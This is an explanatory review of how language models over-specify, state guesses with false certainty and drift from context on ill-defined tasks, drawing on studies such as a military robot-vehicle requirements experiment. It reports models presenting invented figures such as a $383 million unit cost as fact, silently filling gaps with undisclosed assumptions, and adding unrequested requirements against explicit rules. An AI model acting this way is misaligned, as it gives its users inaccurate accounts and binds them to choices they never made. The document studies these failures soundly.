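# Over-specification and false certainty in language models working unsupervised on ill-defined tasks

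## What an ill-defined task is, and three ways to get one wrong

A task is ill-defined when nobody has settled its goal, constraints or test of success at the start. Planning a garden and rewriting a company's sick-leave policy are ill-defined tasks, while factoring a number is well-defined. People usually handle ill-defined tasks by talking to whoever wants the result, trying something, and changing their minds. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, now do some of this work, often without supervision. When unsupervised, they tend to add requirements nobody asked for, present guesses as facts, and lose track of the situation the work is meant to serve.

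In this report, an agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as search, files or a command line. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context and runs its tools. A human checkpoint is a point where work pauses until a person answers a question, corrects the work or approves it.

Suppose the manager of a small clinic gives an agent a one-line instruction, "reduce waiting times at our clinic", and goes home for the night. The agent could make mistakes that go unnoticed until a person first checks its work the next morning.

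### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The standard account of such problems is *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), by the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon. Simon thought it was impossible to define a well-structured problem formally, so he listed six characteristics instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has them, and the clinic case has almost none.

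| A well-structured problem has | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| A definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it | Nobody has said which wait counts, or how short is short enough |
| A space of possibilities that holds the start, the goal and everything between | The options run from a new phone system to a second nurse, and someone can always think of another |
| Known moves from one state to the next | Some changes need the doctors' consent, and nobody has listed which |
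| A place for any knowledge the solver may pick up | A receptionist's remark that patients come early because of the bus fits no column in the booking log |
| An accurate account of what each action does in the world | Nobody can say how patients will react to shorter appointments |
| All of this within a practicable amount of computation and search | Interviewing every patient would take months |

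Whether a problem is ill structured depends on the solver as well as on the problem. Chess has a best move in principle, but no player of Simon's day, human or machine, could compute it, so players used rough estimates and had to rethink the problem after each reply. Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Problems in the world start out ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

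Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, and leaves nearly everything else open. The architect fills in the rest while working. For the heating, the architect recalls an indoor temperature of 70 degrees, a coldest expected day of −5, and a figure for the walls' heat loss. With these numbers, the heating is an ordinary calculation. Simon calls the whole problem "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

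He also saw two risks in this. A designer who solves one piece at a time can forget why an early piece looks as it does, so the finished house may no longer meet a requirement it met months before. The second risk comes up in his discussion of robots. A robot plans with an internal picture of its surroundings, which it has to keep revising because the picture is always incomplete. But any solver tends to fit new information into the categories it already has, which makes the world look tidier than it is.

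### Finding the problem before solving it

Later writers on management and design called the early part of this work problem finding. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, divide it into two steps. In problem discovery, people look widely for signs of trouble and question the problem as it first came to them. In problem definition, they narrow the problem down to a statement someone can act on.

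At the clinic, discovery might show that the complaints come from patients who cannot get through on the phone between eight and nine, not from those who sit longest in the waiting room. Definition might then produce the goal "halve the number of callers who give up", which is different from what the manager asked for but quite possibly what she wanted.

People are not especially good at either step. Sabbah and Li review research in which people impose their own constraints, accept the first problem statement that seems good enough, and prefer a familiar problem to an uncertain one. Managers also jump to solutions. A human consultant might well have read "waiting times" as "minutes in the waiting room" and never looked at the phones. So the fair comparison for an agent is a person with these habits and the same information.

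Sabbah and Li think a language model can widen the search, but their paper is conceptual and its illustrations provide little evidence. In one, they asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model since superseded, to reframe the problem of night-time violence in Kings Cross, Sydney. It offered conventional framings, such as "complex urban dynamics", until they told it to think of the district as a music festival, the framing behind the city's actual solution. They take this as a sign that people must supply the creative step, but it was a single conversation, and they already knew the solution when they steered the model.

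### Three kinds of missing information

Quite a lot is missing from the manager's line, and the gaps differ in where the missing piece is.

The manager knows some of the missing information, such as whether "waiting" means days until an appointment or minutes in the waiting room, and whether there is money for another nurse. The agent can ask her about these. Other information is in records, such as current waits, opening hours and the staff rota, and the agent should look it up rather than ask her. Nobody knows the rest until someone tries something. Shorter appointments might lead patients to come back twice. Or the manager might see a draft timetable with an excellent average wait but two people waiting ninety minutes, and realise that the worst case bothers her more than the average does.

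Only this last kind of gap makes the goal something to discover. If the manager knows the answer but left it out, her request is underspecified, because the goal exists but the agent hasn't been told what it is. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when an assistant could reasonably read the request several ways. The manager may never think to mention that she means the phones.

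*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, by where the missing information was. It was in the systems or the rules in 89.1% of steps and with the customer in 10.9%. An agent that asks the customer whenever it is unsure will therefore mostly be asking the wrong party. These proportions are probably more representative of customer service than of clinics, though, and they don't cover goals still to be discovered, because every τ-bench customer has a fixed goal from the start.

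Li and colleagues also give a way to separate the two cases. The agent writes down several readings of the request, *K* of them, and for each reading *k* estimates a probability distribution *p<sub>k</sub>* over its next action. Let *p̄* be the average of these distributions and *H* the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(p<sub>k</sub>)] + average of H(p<sub>k</sub>).

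The bracket measures how much the right action depends on which reading is correct, and the last term measures the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. Suppose the agent would use the booking calendar for "days until an appointment" and the sign-in sheet for "minutes on a chair", with no doubt in either case. If the two readings are equally likely, the total is one bit, all of it in the bracket, and the agent should ask which is meant. If the agent would instead be equally unsure between the two files under either reading, the whole bit is in the last term, and the agent should look for more information. When both terms are small, it should act.

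This scheme does not cover a manager who does not know what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from that situation in *DiscoverLLM*. In their example, a user asks for an essay in a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone. The user realises they want something restrained but personal only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The researchers built simulated users who can voice only the wishes they have already formed, and who form new ones when the model shows or names a suitable option. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was instructed to help these users, the share of hidden wishes it brought out in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions they could not answer. A similar instruction helped Qwen3-8B, which offered concrete options.

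That result is partly built in, because the simulated users are designed to be unable to answer open questions about wishes they haven't formed. A study with 75 real people gives it some outside support: they were more satisfied and finished sooner with models trained on the method. Even here, every simulated user has a complete set of wishes for the model to find. A clinic manager may not, and an agent that shows her options will then partly shape what she comes to want.

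### Three errors, and how they differ from hallucination

*Over-specification* means adding requirements or details that neither the request nor the evidence supports. *False certainty* means stating something with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Context drift* is a growing gap between what the model is working from and the real situation or what the user needs. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone.

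Suppose the agent reads the right records, describes them accurately and with proper caution, and writes a sensible plan for the phones that fits the clinic. The plan also requires a new booking page in three languages. This requirement is over-specification, even though the agent has overstated no facts, because no one asked for the page and nothing in the records suggests that patients need it.

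A plan can add no requirements and rely on this week's records, yet still show false certainty. For example, it might say "Monday queues are caused by late arrivals" when the log fits a shortage of Monday staff equally well. This would be false certainty even if late arrivals turned out to be the cause.

Context drift would occur if the agent copied the staff rota into its notes at the start of a two-week job and kept planning for three doctors after one left on the fourth day. It might add nothing of its own and hedge its forecasts as the rota in its notes warranted. Each step would follow from the notes, but the notes would be out of date. An agent can also drift from the clinic's needs when the facts haven't changed, for instance by spending the two weeks perfecting the waiting room while callers keep hanging up.

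These errors differ from hallucination in the usual sense, which is a false factual claim, such as an invented law that every patient must be seen within twenty minutes. A requirement for three languages is neither true nor false. But the errors can overlap. An agent that states an invented law flatly also shows false certainty, and if it then designs the timetable around that law, it has over-specified too.

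In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They removed details from research questions and graded the reports against the original, complete questions. Removing the scope (a period, a place, a population) or blurring the technical terms clearly lowered the grades for most agents and question sets. But removing every removable detail did not significantly change the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them (+0.45 points for one agent, −2.14 for another). So a report can be well sourced and still answer a different question from the one the user had in mind. The citation check covered only cited claims in two of the three agents, so it does not rule out more invention elsewhere in the reports.

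The same experiment suggests where the replacement details come from. When the question gave less detail, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the user, and more came from neither the user nor anything the agents had retrieved. Wen and colleagues attribute these words to training. A learned default is the value or reading that a model falls back on because it was common in its training data.

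### When an added constraint is an error

Adding constraints cannot itself be what makes over-specification a fault, because ill-structured problems are solved by adding constraints. The architect in Simon's example does little else, and Simon remarks that clients expect to supply fewer constraints the more distinguished the architect is. An agent that refused to add anything to "reduce waiting times at our clinic" would just return the request unchanged.

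*Position* (2026), which argues for keeping formal languages in use beside natural ones, describes a task as the constraints in the text plus the implicit constraints the user intends. On that view, an added requirement is fine if it is one of those implicit constraints. This is right in principle but hard to apply, because the implicit constraints are in the user's head, and when the goal is still to be discovered, they don't exist yet.

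A usable test has to rely on things a reader can check. A requirement that the manager did not write is an *unwarranted constraint* if a reader cannot trace it to her request or to evidence, and either the agent did not tell her it was an assumption or she can no longer change it. Simon's heating figures pass because the coldest expected day comes from the local climate and the heat loss from a handbook. Recording where each requirement came from also helps his forgetful designer, who can look up why the early piece looks as it does.

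Two cases near the edge show how the test works.

The first is a rule in the plan that patients with chest pain go straight to a nurse, regardless of the queue. The manager didn't ask for this rule, and it will make some other people wait longer. It is still warranted, because the agent can cite the clinic's triage protocol and a manager would leave out something so obvious. The citation matters because "she would obviously want this" could also be used to justify the booking page in three languages.

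The second case is harder. The agent sets appointments at fifteen minutes because many clinics do, and notes the assumption on page nine of the plan. The trace fails because other clinics' practice is weak evidence about this one, whose own appointment lengths are in the log. The agent did disclose the figure, though not prominently. While the plan is a draft, the manager can strike the figure out, so it is a poor assumption but not an unwarranted constraint. It becomes an unwarranted constraint if the agent has already rebuilt the calendar overnight and sent new times to four hundred patients, because by the time the manager reads about the assumption, she can no longer reasonably change it.

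Models differ a good deal in whether they disclose their assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and had another model label how each dealt with missing information. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models more often filled in the missing information without saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller who relies on public transport books a room before noticing that the itinerary assumes a car.

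A requirement can pass the test and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap. This is probably because agents notice the worse gaps, so it doesn't mean they should leave their assumptions unstated. But stating an assumption helps only if somebody reads it and answers.

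### What five silent assumptions cost

A silent assumption is a gap filled without telling the user. One at a time, such assumptions look cheap. Suppose the clinic plan contains five open choices: which wait, which patients, what budget, what appointment length, and whether walk-ins continue. Suppose that the agent's default is right 80% of the time for each, and that the choices are independent. The chance that all five are right is

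0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.328,

or about 33%. On average one of the five is wrong, and the manager has no way to tell which. For an 80% chance of getting all five right, each default would have to be right about 95.6% of the time.

The five choices are probably not independent. If they all depend on a single fact, such as whether this is an ordinary appointment clinic, the defaults are all right or all wrong together, and the chance of a fully correct plan rises to its maximum of 80%. At the other extreme, if the errors never coincide, exactly one default is wrong every time and the chance is zero.

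In a more realistic, intermediate case, 80% of clinics are typical, and each default is right for them 95% of the time. The other 20% are unusual, and each default is right for them only 20% of the time. Each default is still right 80% of the time overall. If the choices are independent within each group, the chance that all five are right is about 62%, nearly double the first figure. A typical clinic gets a fully correct plan 77% of the time, while an unusual one gets four wrong defaults out of five on average and almost never a correct plan. Correlation raises the overall chance of a correct plan but concentrates the failures among users whose situation was rare in training.

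It also changes how much asking a question helps. With five independent choices, one answer from the manager raises the chance of a fully correct plan from 33% to 41%. If all five choices depend on one fact, asking about that fact settles them all.

Running the agent several times and looking for disagreement is a limited check, because the runs are correlated too. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that coding models given short programming tasks with information missing often settled on one reading. In ten attempts at each task, all the programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set. With 25 attempts, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%. Runs can agree on a wrong reading, so their agreement doesn't show that the reading is right.

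### Why these tasks are hard to score

Two consultants could give the clinic quite different plans, both good. That makes it hard to measure how well a model does. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) use much the same definition of an ill-defined task as the one above. No fixed objective standard determines success, and somebody has to interpret or judge. They then show that existing tests are bad at evaluating models on such tasks.

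Their most striking example is IFEval, which tests instruction-following by checking surface features such as length and letter counts. A dummy program that always outputs "AAA" scored 17.55 on it, while GPT-2, an early language model, scored 19.72. An IFEval item can include an ill-defined task, such as writing a story, but the test scores only the well-defined requirements, such as the number of times a letter appears.

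The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answers, but its scores are noisy too. On ComplexBench, another instruction-following test, the same judge's totals for the same answers varied by up to 2% between random seeds. A single total can also conceal changes in separate qualities. When Zhou and Shbita adjusted the prompt for a model that draws diagrams from descriptions, its score for logic rose from 67.71 to 80.58 while its overall score fell. They recommend scoring each quality separately and using ordinary code for whatever it can check. At the clinic, a script could confirm that the plan stays within budget, but deciding whether it deals with the right wait would still take judgement.

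Many experimenters avoid the difficulty by deleting part of a complete request and using the deleted text as the answer key. *LHAW* (2026) removes goals, constraints, inputs or context. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents whose constraints were missing or ambiguous finished nearly as many tasks as before, but their compliance with the original constraints fell by 73.0 points. This method gives clear measurements for underspecified requests, where somebody has the missing information, but it can't test how an agent handles the manager who changes her mind on seeing the first timetable, because there was never a complete request to delete from.

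## Writing requirements for a military robot vehicle

Another way to score a model on an ill-defined task is to give it a job that experts have already done and compare the results. Before anyone designs a satellite or a vehicle, systems engineers write requirements, which state what it must achieve and turn an ill-defined problem into one that designers can work on. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write passages of requirements documents for a robot vehicle and compared them with the passages that a team of engineers had written.

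### The documents and the prompts

The vehicle, Bulldog, is fictional. Staff at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains people who buy equipment for the US military, invented it for teaching. It drives without a crew, finds landmines, attacks enemy vehicles, and works with a drone and a command centre. The teaching case comes with seven or eight documents. The most important here is the Capability Description Document, which sets out what the vehicle's users need it to do.

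Topcu and colleagues cut these documents into passages of one or two paragraphs and wrote 52 prompts, each asking for one passage. They ran every prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an early Claude. Before each prompt, they gave the model the same instructions, which cast it as a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience and described Bulldog and three of its missions. They also asked it to be verbose, use military terminology and avoid phrases such as "as an AI language model". They ran each prompt separately, so the models could not use one answer when writing another.

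The researchers used three versions of the prompts. In the first, they named the passage and, for many passages, requested a threshold (the minimum acceptable value) and an objective (the value to aim for). In the second, they gave more detail about the content, for example by requesting a brief rationale. In the third, they added a length limit, such as four sentences, based on the length of the experts' own passage.

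They compared the texts using MAUVE, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles a collection of human-written ones. The score falls if the model writes things people would be unlikely to write or fails to write things people do. With the first two versions of the prompts, no model scored above 0.0003. With the third, GPT-4 scored 0.9137, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.9749 and Claude 0.9932.

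So a length limit taken from the answer key moved the score from almost the bottom of the scale to almost the top. MAUVE also needs at least 50 texts, preferably well over 100, and this experiment had 52. The scores are therefore weak evidence even of similarity, and they do not measure the quality of the content.

Two analysts read the best-scoring set, Claude's answers to the third version, and noted, among other things, whether each statement could be traced to the prompt. They worked separately, but the coding was not blind because they knew a model had written the text. A third analyst grouped their notes into three kinds of failure, and the team then looked for counterexamples.

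### Requirements that come too early

The researchers call the first failure premature requirements definition. One prompt asked for a "very brief" attribute under the heading "Environmental". In one sentence, the experts required the vehicle to comply with US environmental regulations and with the international treaties the US has signed. Although the prompt had not asked for a figure, Claude wrote that the vehicle "shall be operable" from −20 to +60 degrees Celsius, and in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather".

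In these two passages, the experts took "environmental" to mean environmental law, while Claude took it to mean the vehicle's surroundings. Topcu and colleagues point out that Claude's reading fits a Defense Department framework, which counts weather, terrain and electromagnetic interference as environmental factors. The reading is defensible, but the temperature range is not, because no standard, analysis or mission description supports it. The list is also incomplete, so a designer who treated it as complete might protect the vehicle from sand but not from radio interference.

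More than half of Claude's answers to 35 prompts of this kind contained "shall" statements, the usual wording for a binding requirement. Several of the experts' published passages also contain "shall", but the researchers do not give a count for them, so it is unclear whether Claude used such statements more often than the experts did.

A second pair of passages is better evidence. This prompt asked for performance measures for sharing data with other forces. The experts wanted target data sent in under 10 seconds, ideally under 5, and contact with an AC-130 gunship made in under 10 seconds, ideally under 3. They also wanted the link to the vehicle's operator to work more than 98% of the time. Claude set a distance instead, requiring data exchange between at least two unmanned vehicles at a range of 10 km, ideally 50 km, and left out the gunship.

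The standing instructions mention the gunship and explain that Bulldog must keep a laser on the target for 5 to 10 seconds to communicate with the aircraft. This gave Claude a basis for a time limit, but Claude did not use it. The distances Claude supplied have no basis in the instructions.

### A vehicle that costs more than a fighter jet

The second failure is the unsubstantiated estimate. Asked for the cost of one vehicle, Claude gave a threshold of $383 million and an objective of $351 million. The experts' figures were $0.60 million and $0.50 million. Claude's threshold is about 640 times theirs. An Abrams tank costs about $15 million, and Topcu and colleagues note that Claude's threshold is higher than even the price of an F-35 fighter.

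Another prompt was about the total cost of owning the fleet. The experts allowed $3,500 million over 15 years. Claude allowed $25 million over about five years for buying the vehicles and keeping them running, which would buy roughly a fifteenth of one vehicle at Claude's own unit price.

Claude never saw the two answers together, so it could not have noticed the contradiction. But the figures should still have been compatible if both had come from a single rough idea of what such a vehicle costs. Claude presented them with false certainty, stating the financial year for its prices, supplying thresholds and objectives, and explaining that the lower unit cost would allow "maximum procurement" within the budget.

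### Ninety-six hours without resupply

For the third failure, the propensity to overspecify, the main example concerns logistics. The prompt asked for a performance measure covering deployment, distribution and maintenance. The experts chose operational availability, the share of time the vehicle is fit for use, with a threshold above 0.80 and an objective above 0.95. They also gave the formula:

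availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time + logistics delay),

where each term is an average. Claude instead required the vehicle to operate for 96 hours without resupply, and ideally for 336. Its rationale names the same three averages but never connects them to the number of hours. There is no fixed connection, because a vehicle could refuel twice a day and hardly ever break down, or carry two weeks of fuel and spend half its life in a workshop.

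Claude's answer on protecting forces overreached in a different way, by setting a requirement so broad that a mine-clearing robot could not be tested against it. The experts asked for a probability of detecting mines above 0.95, ideally above 0.99, while Claude required the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information against attack, terrorism, accidents, natural disasters and disease.

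### What an early false bound does to a design

A capability document comes near the start of a project. Engineers use it to derive detailed requirements and then compare possible designs. A limit included at this stage rules out designs before anyone has looked at them.

Designers can meet the experts' availability figure with better components or a better supply of parts, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a vehicle runs for 100 hours between failures, takes 5 hours to repair and waits 20 hours for parts. Its availability is 100/125, or 0.80. A less reliable vehicle that fails after every 50 hours of running also reaches 0.80 if repairs and waiting together take 12.5 hours.

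A 96-hour rule limits the engineers' choice. They need a larger fuel tank or battery, which adds weight and takes up space, and the vehicle might then no longer fit in the standard shipping container that the experts require elsewhere in the document. To make it fit, the engineers might shrink something useful, such as the mine detector.

Numbers belong in capability documents, and the experts' passages are full of them. The 96-hour figure would be reasonable if a commander had said that patrols last four days. But nobody said this, and Claude did not mark the figure as an assumption, so it is an unwarranted constraint.

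Such errors become more expensive to correct the later they are found. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the cost of fixing a faulty requirement. Compared with fixing it while the requirements are still being written, fixing it costs about 8 times as much during design, 20 times in manufacturing, 100 times in integration and testing, and more than 1,500 times once the system is in use. An unnecessary requirement may also go unnoticed, because a finished vehicle that runs for 96 hours passes the test. The only sign of the mistake is that the vehicle is heavier and more expensive than it needed to be.

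### A conjecture about where the figures came from

Topcu and colleagues suggest that the model uses phrases in the prompt as anchors, matches them to similar documents from its training, and takes terms and values from those documents. The 10 km range might then come from combining the standing instructions, which mention control of the vehicle within and beyond line of sight, with ranges from documents about other vehicles. The $383 million might be the development cost of an entire programme.

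This is plausible and resembles the learned defaults that Wen and colleagues inferred from agents' search terms, but it is conjecture. The researchers had no access to the training data, did not look inside the models, and ran no tests such as removing the line-of-sight sentence to see whether the distances disappeared.

### Which findings survive

The set-up made some of these failures very likely. The cost and logistics prompts required a threshold and an objective, but the standing instructions give no budget, fleet size or patrol length. The experts' figures of $0.60 million and 0.80 are not in the instructions either, and because Bulldog is fictional, they are correct mainly in the sense that its inventors chose them. A human engineer with the same prompt would also have had to make up figures or decline.

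Topcu and colleagues find it concerning that Claude did not refuse to estimate the cost or at least warn the reader, but their instructions discouraged this. They told Claude to write as a veteran engineer and banned the phrase that models of that period typically used to begin such a warning. Training also discourages refusal, since it tends to reward an answer over an admission of ignorance.

This objection applies most strongly to the 96-hour requirement. Claude had to give some figure, and the experts' own figure would look just as arbitrary to someone who had read only the prompt. Claude can still be criticized for picking a measure that does not cover maintenance, which was requested in the prompt.

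The cost figures are stronger evidence. The prompt required Claude to give a number, but Claude chose one 25 times the price of a tank, even though tank prices are public. The temperature range is also good evidence, because the prompt did not ask for a figure, and so are the distances, because the instructions contained better material. But each of these is a single example. The study covers one fictional vehicle, and the researchers did not measure how much the answers varied from run to run, so we can't tell from it how often a model makes such mistakes.

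The benchmark was sometimes more restrictive than Claude's requirements. For transport, the experts insisted on standard containers, which limits the vehicle's size quite tightly, while Claude listed ships, cargo aircraft, railways and heavy helicopters. The researchers thought this list useful as a suggestion, since each means of transport exposes the vehicle to different shocks and vibrations. They also found Claude good at following a format and summarising the background.

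The finding I would least expect better prompts to overturn is the gap between style and substance.

One of the answers that scored 0.99 for resemblance to expert writing described a robot more expensive than an F-35, which shows that expert-sounding text can be badly wrong.

### Newer models writing requirements

All three models are long out of date. Later studies use different systems and prompts, so they cannot show whether a newer model would still misprice Bulldog, but several test for the same habits.

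For *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of twelve interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. In interviews of about an hour each, staff described how they worked and what they wanted to automate. The researchers first asked the model to extract only the requirements that people had explicitly stated. They tried four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

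At the best setting, the model returned 22 requirements. These included all 16 on the researchers' list (73% of the output) and six additions. At the highest temperature, it returned 37, of which only 41% were on the list. Two thirds of the additions came from people mentioning that they did something by hand. For example, when someone remarked that reviewing performance data was manual and could be slow, the model recorded a wish to automate it, even though the prompt contained a rule against this inference.

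In the second step, the researchers asked the model for unstated requirements, each with a rationale and a link to the passage it was based on. Two company experts rated the 104 results, and on average they thought 75% would save time. The experts agreed only moderately, and they often complained that technical details were missing or that the company's tools could not do what the model proposed. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the results as starting points for discussion, not as requirements ready to implement.

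The same kind of inference was an error in the first step but useful in the second, where readers knew that the model had inferred the requirement, could see where it came from and could reject it.

Asking a model for sources also seems to reduce additions. *ReqInOne* (2025) describes a system that writes software requirements and prompts the model to trace each one to the source text. With Llama 3 or GPT-4o, it produced fewer ungrounded requirements than the baseline. Models may do better still when a person has already said what they want. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), raters preferred a model's rewording of people's requirements to the originals on alignment, readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity, although the rewording occasionally shifted the meaning.

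The additions in the eSentire study are also far more sensible than a $383 million robot. This is an improvement, but it probably makes them harder to spot.

### Newer models judging requirements

If models could catch unnecessary requirements, one model could check another's work. Shefa and colleagues, who include two of the Bulldog researchers, tested this with ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge for a small robotic device on the International Space Station. Three members of the team agreed on the faults in each requirement, and each model then judged the whole set 100 times.

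Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, found a median of 33% of the faults and raised false alarms on 11% of the points where the experts saw no fault. GPT-5 found 47% of the faults but raised false alarms on 24% of those points. Among older models, Claude Opus 4.1 caught 3% of the faults and GPT-4o caught none in a typical run. Newer models did not always find more, as GPT-5.5 found only 30%, compared with GPT-5's 47%.

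Opus 4.7 never identified an unnecessary requirement, and in a typical run it marked two of the twelve necessary ones as unnecessary. This is a bad sign for over-specification, but the test was very small. The published error rates imply that the set contained only one unnecessary requirement, which the model missed 100 times. The prompt was also basic, with no worked examples, and Shefa and colleagues expect better prompting to help.

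Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*. They asked 21 engineers whether each of 20 requirements for a hospital equipment tracker was acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 85% of the individual judgements, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 48% for Llama 3.

The 85% figure cannot be right as described. The engineers disagreed so much that, by the paper's own counts, no single set of verdicts could match more than about 69% of their judgements. The figure may be agreement with the majority on 17 of the 20 requirements, but the majority rejected 18 of them, so a program that rejected everything would have done better. The study's more useful observation is that models and engineers often gave different reasons for the same verdict. The models cited broken writing rules, while the engineers cited missing context and unclear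 intent. Levy and colleagues recommend leaving judgements of necessity and feasibility mainly to people.

### Reframing the problem

In all these studies, somebody had already decided what the problem was. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model helps designers make that decision. Its opening example is an office where employees complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but if the real problem is the boredom of waiting, the designers can improve the waiting area.

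The researchers recruited 456 people online who had design experience and randomly assigned each one of three problems and one of four ways of working. One group worked alone. The other three used GPT-4o: one talked with it in ordinary conversation, one had it generate finished reframings, and one used it to follow a nine-step method by the design researcher Kees Dorst. Each person wrote two reframings and chose the better one. Fifteen people who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated the results without knowing how each had been produced.

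In one problem, a growing office can no longer agree on where to have lunch together. Turning the decision into a game, with points for joining outings, was rated high for both novelty and usefulness, while a rota was rated useful but not novel.

After exclusions, 280 people remained, 218 of whom had used the model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in novelty or usefulness between those who had used the model and those who had not, or between any of the four ways of working. The model's users still rated it fairly helpful. Of the 93 who reported difficulty building on its ideas, 31 said the ideas were not novel.

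These results do not rule out a modest benefit. Shin and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium effects, and only 62 people worked alone. Each rater reviewed 36 reframings, so each reframing received only about two ratings and the scores were probably noisy. The exclusions were also uneven, because the researchers removed people who were given the model but did not use it and had no equivalent rule for people working alone.

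Among people who used the model, those who did well on the quiz produced reframings 12.54% more novel than the others' reframings. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widens the gap between experts and novices. But they don't report directly testing whether the gap was larger with the model than without it, and a similar gap without the model could easily have gone undetected among 62 people.

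GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might offer better ideas, but it would still have only a written description to work from. One participant complained that the model did not understand why the shared lunch mattered to the office, and neither the participant nor the model had access to anyone who ate there.

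## Requests whose details arrive late or never

Each model in the Bulldog study wrote its passage and never got a reply, but in ordinary use people do reply. The clinic manager might read the agent's plan in the morning and mention that she meant the phones, or she might accept the plan without noticing that it deals with a different complaint. Researchers have tested both what happens when details come late and what happens when they never come.

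### One instruction in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took test problems that state everything at once and split them across several messages. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages supply his speed, his target, the melting, and the irrelevant fact that he is fighting his sister.

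The first piece always gives the general aim, and the others make sense in any order. The researchers used a language model to propose how to split each instruction. They discarded an instruction if models given a plain list of its pieces scored less than 80% of their score on the original, and they checked the rest by hand.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing which piece came next, so it could answer a question if one of the pieces contained the answer. Its prompt described a lazy user who volunteers little. The researchers did not tell the model under test that more details would follow. The model could propose an answer after every message, and the researchers counted the best one.

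In the final version of their paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, solutions to school maths problems, table captions, and document summaries.

As a control, the models also got all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, and scored 95.1% of what they had scored on the original instruction. When the same pieces came one per message, they scored about 61% of the original score. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93.0% of the time from the original instruction, 86.5% of the time from the list and 46.0% of the time over several messages. The researchers had already discarded instructions that did badly as lists, so the list scores were bound to be fairly close to the original ones. The control still shows that the pieces contained what the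 models needed, in words they could use.

Splitting an instruction across just two messages made GPT-4o much less consistent. In a smaller experiment, the researchers cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs on the same instruction was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 points with two messages, and 71 with eight.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when each message added two more German sentences to translate as when they got the whole text at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Most of the clinic manager's afterthoughts would be more like the detail about melting.

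### Ability and unreliability

Because a model's output varies from run to run, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. If *S* is the set of ten scores, then

ability = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*.

The paper's measure of ability, aptitude, is roughly a model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. With the instructions split, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points for both strong and weak models.

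The paper explains the difference between ability and unreliability with an imaginary model that always solves nine of ten complete instructions and never solves the tenth, so it averages 90. In conversation, its average falls to 60. If it now always solves six and never solves the other four, its ability has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine in six or seven runs out of ten, its ability is still 90, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

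These measures are rather crude on the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. A model that solves an instruction in anywhere from two to eight of ten runs scores 100 for both ability and unreliability on it. So the small fall in ability means only that the models could still solve most instructions some of the time. But that still shows that the failures were spread over many instructions instead of being confined to a few hard ones, and that whether a model solved an instruction often depended on how the conversation went.

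### From an early guess to a wrong total

In one of the published conversations, a user asks the small model Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimates the calories in each.

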